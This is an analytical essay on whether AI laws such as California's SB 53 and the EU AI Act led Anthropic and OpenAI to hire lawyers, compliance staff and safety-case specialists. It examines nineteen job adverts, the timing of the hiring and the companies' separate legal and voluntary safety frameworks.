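The veto of SB 1047 on 29 September 2024 offers a rough test. If Anthropic had been preparing mainly for that bill, its interest in safety cases should have faded afterwards. Sixteen days later, it adopted the version of the RSP that drew on safety case methods. But the company had probably drafted most of the text before the veto, and it had reason to expect another bill. Governor Gavin Newsom wrote in his veto message, quoted in the California Assembly's analysis of SB 53, that safety protocols "must be adopted", and he then convened a working group on frontier models.

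Less than eight weeks after SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, Anthropic dropped its firm commitment to pause if it lacked a sufficient safety case. It had expanded its formal commitment to safety cases just after an earlier bill failed. One would expect the opposite pattern if legal duties had led to these commitments. However, two events at one company are weak evidence, and Anthropic attributed the 2026 change to competition.

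Legal and compliance hiring follows the legal calendar more closely. OpenAI posted *Senior Legal Program Manager* (2025) on 30 May 2025, two months before the EU duties began to apply. Anthropic also advertised in 2025 for someone to develop compliance programmes covering the AI Act. In 2026, the year the European Commission gained its enforcement powers, Anthropic sought a compliance officer in Dublin. But Anthropic already had a Compliance Team by May 2024, when it sought a Risk Manager to work with that team.

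### Nineteen job adverts

Timing shows when companies looked for people, but the duties in the adverts are better evidence of what they wanted done. The sample here has six adverts from 2024 and thirteen from 2026. All come from Anthropic or OpenAI and concern severe risks from frontier models or the regulation of AI. Each goes into one of six categories according to its main duties:

- writing safety arguments
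- attacking them, or the evidence behind them
- evaluation and safeguards, including research on either
- programme management, which means coordinating other people's safety work
- compliance, which means tracking and testing whether the company meets its obligations
- legal work, including advice on proposed laws

Anthropic's *AI Compliance Officer* post in Dublin pays €200,000 to €255,000. The officer turns the AI Act and similar laws into internal controls, tests those controls on a schedule and keeps the company ready for inspections. Familiarity with how companies develop and evaluate AI is preferred but not required. The officer also briefs the board regularly, a duty that the person who coordinates risk reports does not have.

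Anthropic's *Regulatory Counsel, AI Regulation* is for a US lawyer responsible for the safety and transparency frameworks that regulation requires, and for model documentation and incident reporting. Anthropic wanted this lawyer to advise on new laws while they were still taking shape, so in this case at least, it was hiring for duties it expected. It sought another lawyer for rules outside the United States. OpenAI's *Senior Counsel, AI & Product Compliance* pays $330,000 to $366,000. That job and Anthropic's international one also cover European and British laws on online content, so a duty to justify safety accounts for only part of each.

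OpenAI's *Research Program Manager, Governance* is the 2026 post that comes closest to stress-testing. It pays $239,000 to $328,000. The holder prepares assessments for governance bodies and senior leaders, tests assumptions, looks for conflicting evidence and records unresolved questions, but most of the duties involve coordination.

The earliest OpenAI advert in the sample, for a *European AI Safety Policy Lead*, was online by June 2024. The job counts as legal work here because OpenAI wanted someone who could judge how proposed laws would affect its research and products, although that person did not have to be a lawyer.

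| Main duties | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Writing arguments | 1: Safety Case Specialist (Anthropic) | 0 |
| Attacking arguments | 0 | 0 |
| Evaluation and safeguards | 3: Evaluations Manager, Safety Cases Manager, Head of Responsible Scaling (Anthropic) | 3: researchers on risk mitigations, loss of control and recursive self-improvement (OpenAI) |
| Programme management | 0 | 6: RSP programme manager, advertised in January and in July, and research operations (Anthropic); managers for governance, safety and safeguards (OpenAI) |
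| Compliance | 1: Risk Manager (Anthropic) | 1: AI Compliance Officer (Anthropic) |
| Legal | 1: European AI Safety Policy Lead (OpenAI) | 3: US and international counsel (Anthropic), Senior Counsel (OpenAI) |
| Total | 6 | 13 |

Legal and compliance posts make up two of the six adverts in 2024, which is a third, and four of the thirteen in 2026, which is slightly less. They did not crowd out the other jobs, at least in this sample. The change is in programme management, which went from none to six. If those six adverts had fallen at random among the nineteen, the chance that all of them would land in 2026 is

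C(13,6) / C(19,6) = 1,716 / 27,132 = 0.063

or about 6 per cent. So chance alone would not often produce this pattern.

Selection bias is a bigger problem for this sample than chance. A search for compliance posts will find some, and old adverts survive only if a recruitment site copied them. Five of the six adverts from 2024 are Anthropic's, so the comparison over time is partly a comparison between companies. The sample also omits a second Safety Case Specialist, whom Anthropic mentioned in its waiting-list advert for generalists.

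The sample badly undercounts evaluation and safeguards posts in 2026. It includes none at Anthropic, although Axios counted 32 openings there in July for people to prevent misuse. In November, 80,000 Hours listed 67 safety, policy and security openings at the two companies, about five times as many as the whole 2026 sample. The table therefore can't be used to estimate what share of new staff were lawyers. It shows only that both companies recruited coordinators and lawyers in 2026, and that advertised posts for people to write or critique safety arguments full-time were hard to find.

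The count also depends on which posts the sample includes. It leaves out the customer-trust and sanctions posts, as well as Anthropic's *Compliance Governance & Oversight Lead*, who manages training, reporting and the testing of controls for compliance in general. It also leaves out two Anthropic security posts. The *Head of Security Risk* (2026) runs a small team that assesses threats to the company. For the *Staff+ Security Engineer, Risk Engineering* post (2026), Anthropic preferred applicants who know "what compliance does and does not buy you". With all five included, legal and compliance posts would rise to seven of eighteen, but customers and the share listing would explain much of the increase.

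Job titles are a poor guide to whether a post is in safety assurance or compliance. OpenAI's *Program Manager, Product Lifecycle Assurance*, for example, sounds like a safety assurance post but belongs to the security compliance team.

### One advert, two categories

Anthropic advertised twice in 2026 for an RSP programme manager. In January, it wanted a generalist to help analyse risks and find practical ways to reduce them. By July, it was asking for at least eight years' experience running compliance or governance programmes and for "rigorous compliance-program instincts". The top salary had fallen from $285,000 to $235,000.

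The six duties in the July version divide evenly.

| Duty | Category |
|---|---|
| Keep a record of every model and the RSP obligations it triggers | Compliance |
| Keep the tracker of RSP commitments | Compliance |
| Gather the reviews due before each launch and confirm that the model meets the standard | Compliance |
| Manage risk reports and capability reports through to publication | Programme management |
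| Take new versions of the RSP through review and board approval | Programme management |
| Represent the RSP programme in launch meetings and system card reviews | Programme management |

The post counts as programme management in the sample because the holder depends on other teams for nearly everything. Giving more weight to the qualifications would make it a compliance post and raise the 2026 legal and compliance total from four to five. A broader definition of assurance would raise the number of assurance posts from none to three out of thirteen. It would include Anthropic's research operations specialist and OpenAI's researcher on recursive self-improvement, who both do some work on safety arguments, and OpenAI's governance manager, who questions such arguments.

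Even if the July post is compliance work, that is weak evidence that a law created the post. The obligations it covers come from Anthropic's voluntary policy, and Anthropic said it needed someone because of an "accelerating model launch cadence". Each new model means more reviews, deadlines and documents, regardless of who requires them.

### Separate documents for the law and for safety

Both companies now have one document to satisfy the law and a separate policy to guide their own decisions. On 28 May 2026, OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework, designed to meet the "baseline legal requirements" of several AI laws. It serves as both the framework California requires and the public summary the European Code calls for. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) called the older Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks, including where its practices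 go beyond the law.

Anthropic had made the same division before SB 53 took effect. It published a Frontier Compliance Framework for that law and other regulations, and described the RSP as its voluntary safety policy. In the current RSP, Anthropic says it wants the policy to focus on the catastrophic risks it considers most important and will address other legal requirements elsewhere. It uses "catastrophic risk" in the ordinary sense, for dangers such as threats to human existence, and leaves the statutory definitions to the compliance documents.

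The law has made the companies describe, in their legal documents, how they handle some risks that their own policies treat differently or leave out. OpenAI's document covers the risk of a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes $1 billion of damage, whereas its Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The legal document also covers manipulation of the public, though OpenAI calls its approach to that danger exploratory. Anthropic's compliance framework includes cyberattacks, for which the RSP has no capability threshold.

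Separating the published framework from the document that guides research protects technical judgement. California can penalise a developer that breaks its published framework, so a lawyer reviewing the framework has reason to remove any promise the company might fail to keep. If the same document also guided research, the safety team might lose its most demanding goals. With separate documents, researchers can set a difficult target and publicly admit it if they miss. They can also change a test as soon as they find that it no longer works, without checking whether the old wording was legally binding.

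On a less favourable interpretation, a company can meet its legal duty without that judgement. Suppose Larkfield promises in its legal framework to "assess safeguards before release", and its internal policy requires the red team to test every route to the model. If Larkfield drops the internal rule as a launch approaches, it still keeps its promise because it assessed some safeguards, but nobody has to find the contractor tool. A capable lawyer could write that framework without meeting the red team. Some of the text is available for free, since METR (2025) published an example of a European safety framework with sample language and blanks to fill in, though METR warned that it may not fully comply with the Code.

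Anthropic's argument for SB 53 supports this worry. Anthropic wrote that the law would keep companies from quietly abandoning their safety practices as models improved or competition grew. Anthropic put its legal commitments in a document separate from the RSP, so it could still loosen the RSP. When it did so in February, the framework that California can enforce did not automatically change.

How much the separation matters depends on the law. California requires a framework and summaries, which a legal team could largely write from other people's results. Europe also requires a justification for each model, and OpenAI commits to documenting one, informed by its Safety Advisory Group and outside experts "as available and appropriate". That wording allows a justification without input from either, but a lawyer alone would struggle to answer a regulator's technical questions. The full European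 reports are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether the justifications sent to the AI Office had such input.

So far the separation has left both companies free to exceed legal requirements and to scale back their own promises. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development when the law did not require it to, and Anthropic scaled back its promises in February.

### Different companies under the same rules

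Companies under the same rules responded differently, which suggests that expected duties were not the main cause of assurance hiring. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI all made the Seoul commitments and signed at least the safety chapter of the European Code. Anthropic looked for safety case specialists in 2024, OpenAI later ran a safety cases programme, and Google wrote a requirement for safety cases into its own framework. But the Future of Life Institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI in 2026. Differences in the companies' own policies explain this contrast better than a rule they share. It also fits Greenblatt's view that less responsible companies respond least, although xAI may just disclose less.

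Meta is the best evidence that law influenced reporting, because it promised fuller reports three months after California's law took effect. The European Code cannot be the reason, since Meta had refused to sign it. But by then Meta also had a new research organisation and a new model, and either could have led to better reporting.

Google's four frontier safety adverts from 2026 are all for research, engineering or governance. They are weak evidence on whether it needed more legal work, because a company of its size had a large legal department long before these laws and could give that department the new work without advertising.

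The evidence that expected duties led companies to fund new posts is strongest for legal hiring. Companies advertised legal posts around the dates when laws took effect, and all four legal and compliance adverts in the 2026 sample were for work on AI regulation. These jobs would hardly exist in the same form without actual or expected duties. The evidence that such duties paid for assurance is much weaker. Anthropic created its first assurance posts because of its own policy, and judging by the timing, the prospect of regulation could at most have helped persuade the company to fund them.

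The claim that duties paid mainly for lawyers is also too strong. The job adverts don't show how many people each company hired because of a law, or what those people do now. Programme managers are the hardest to classify. They may not know themselves whether their jobs are funded for the risk report that Anthropic chose to write or the Model Report that Europe requires, because they collect the same test results for both.
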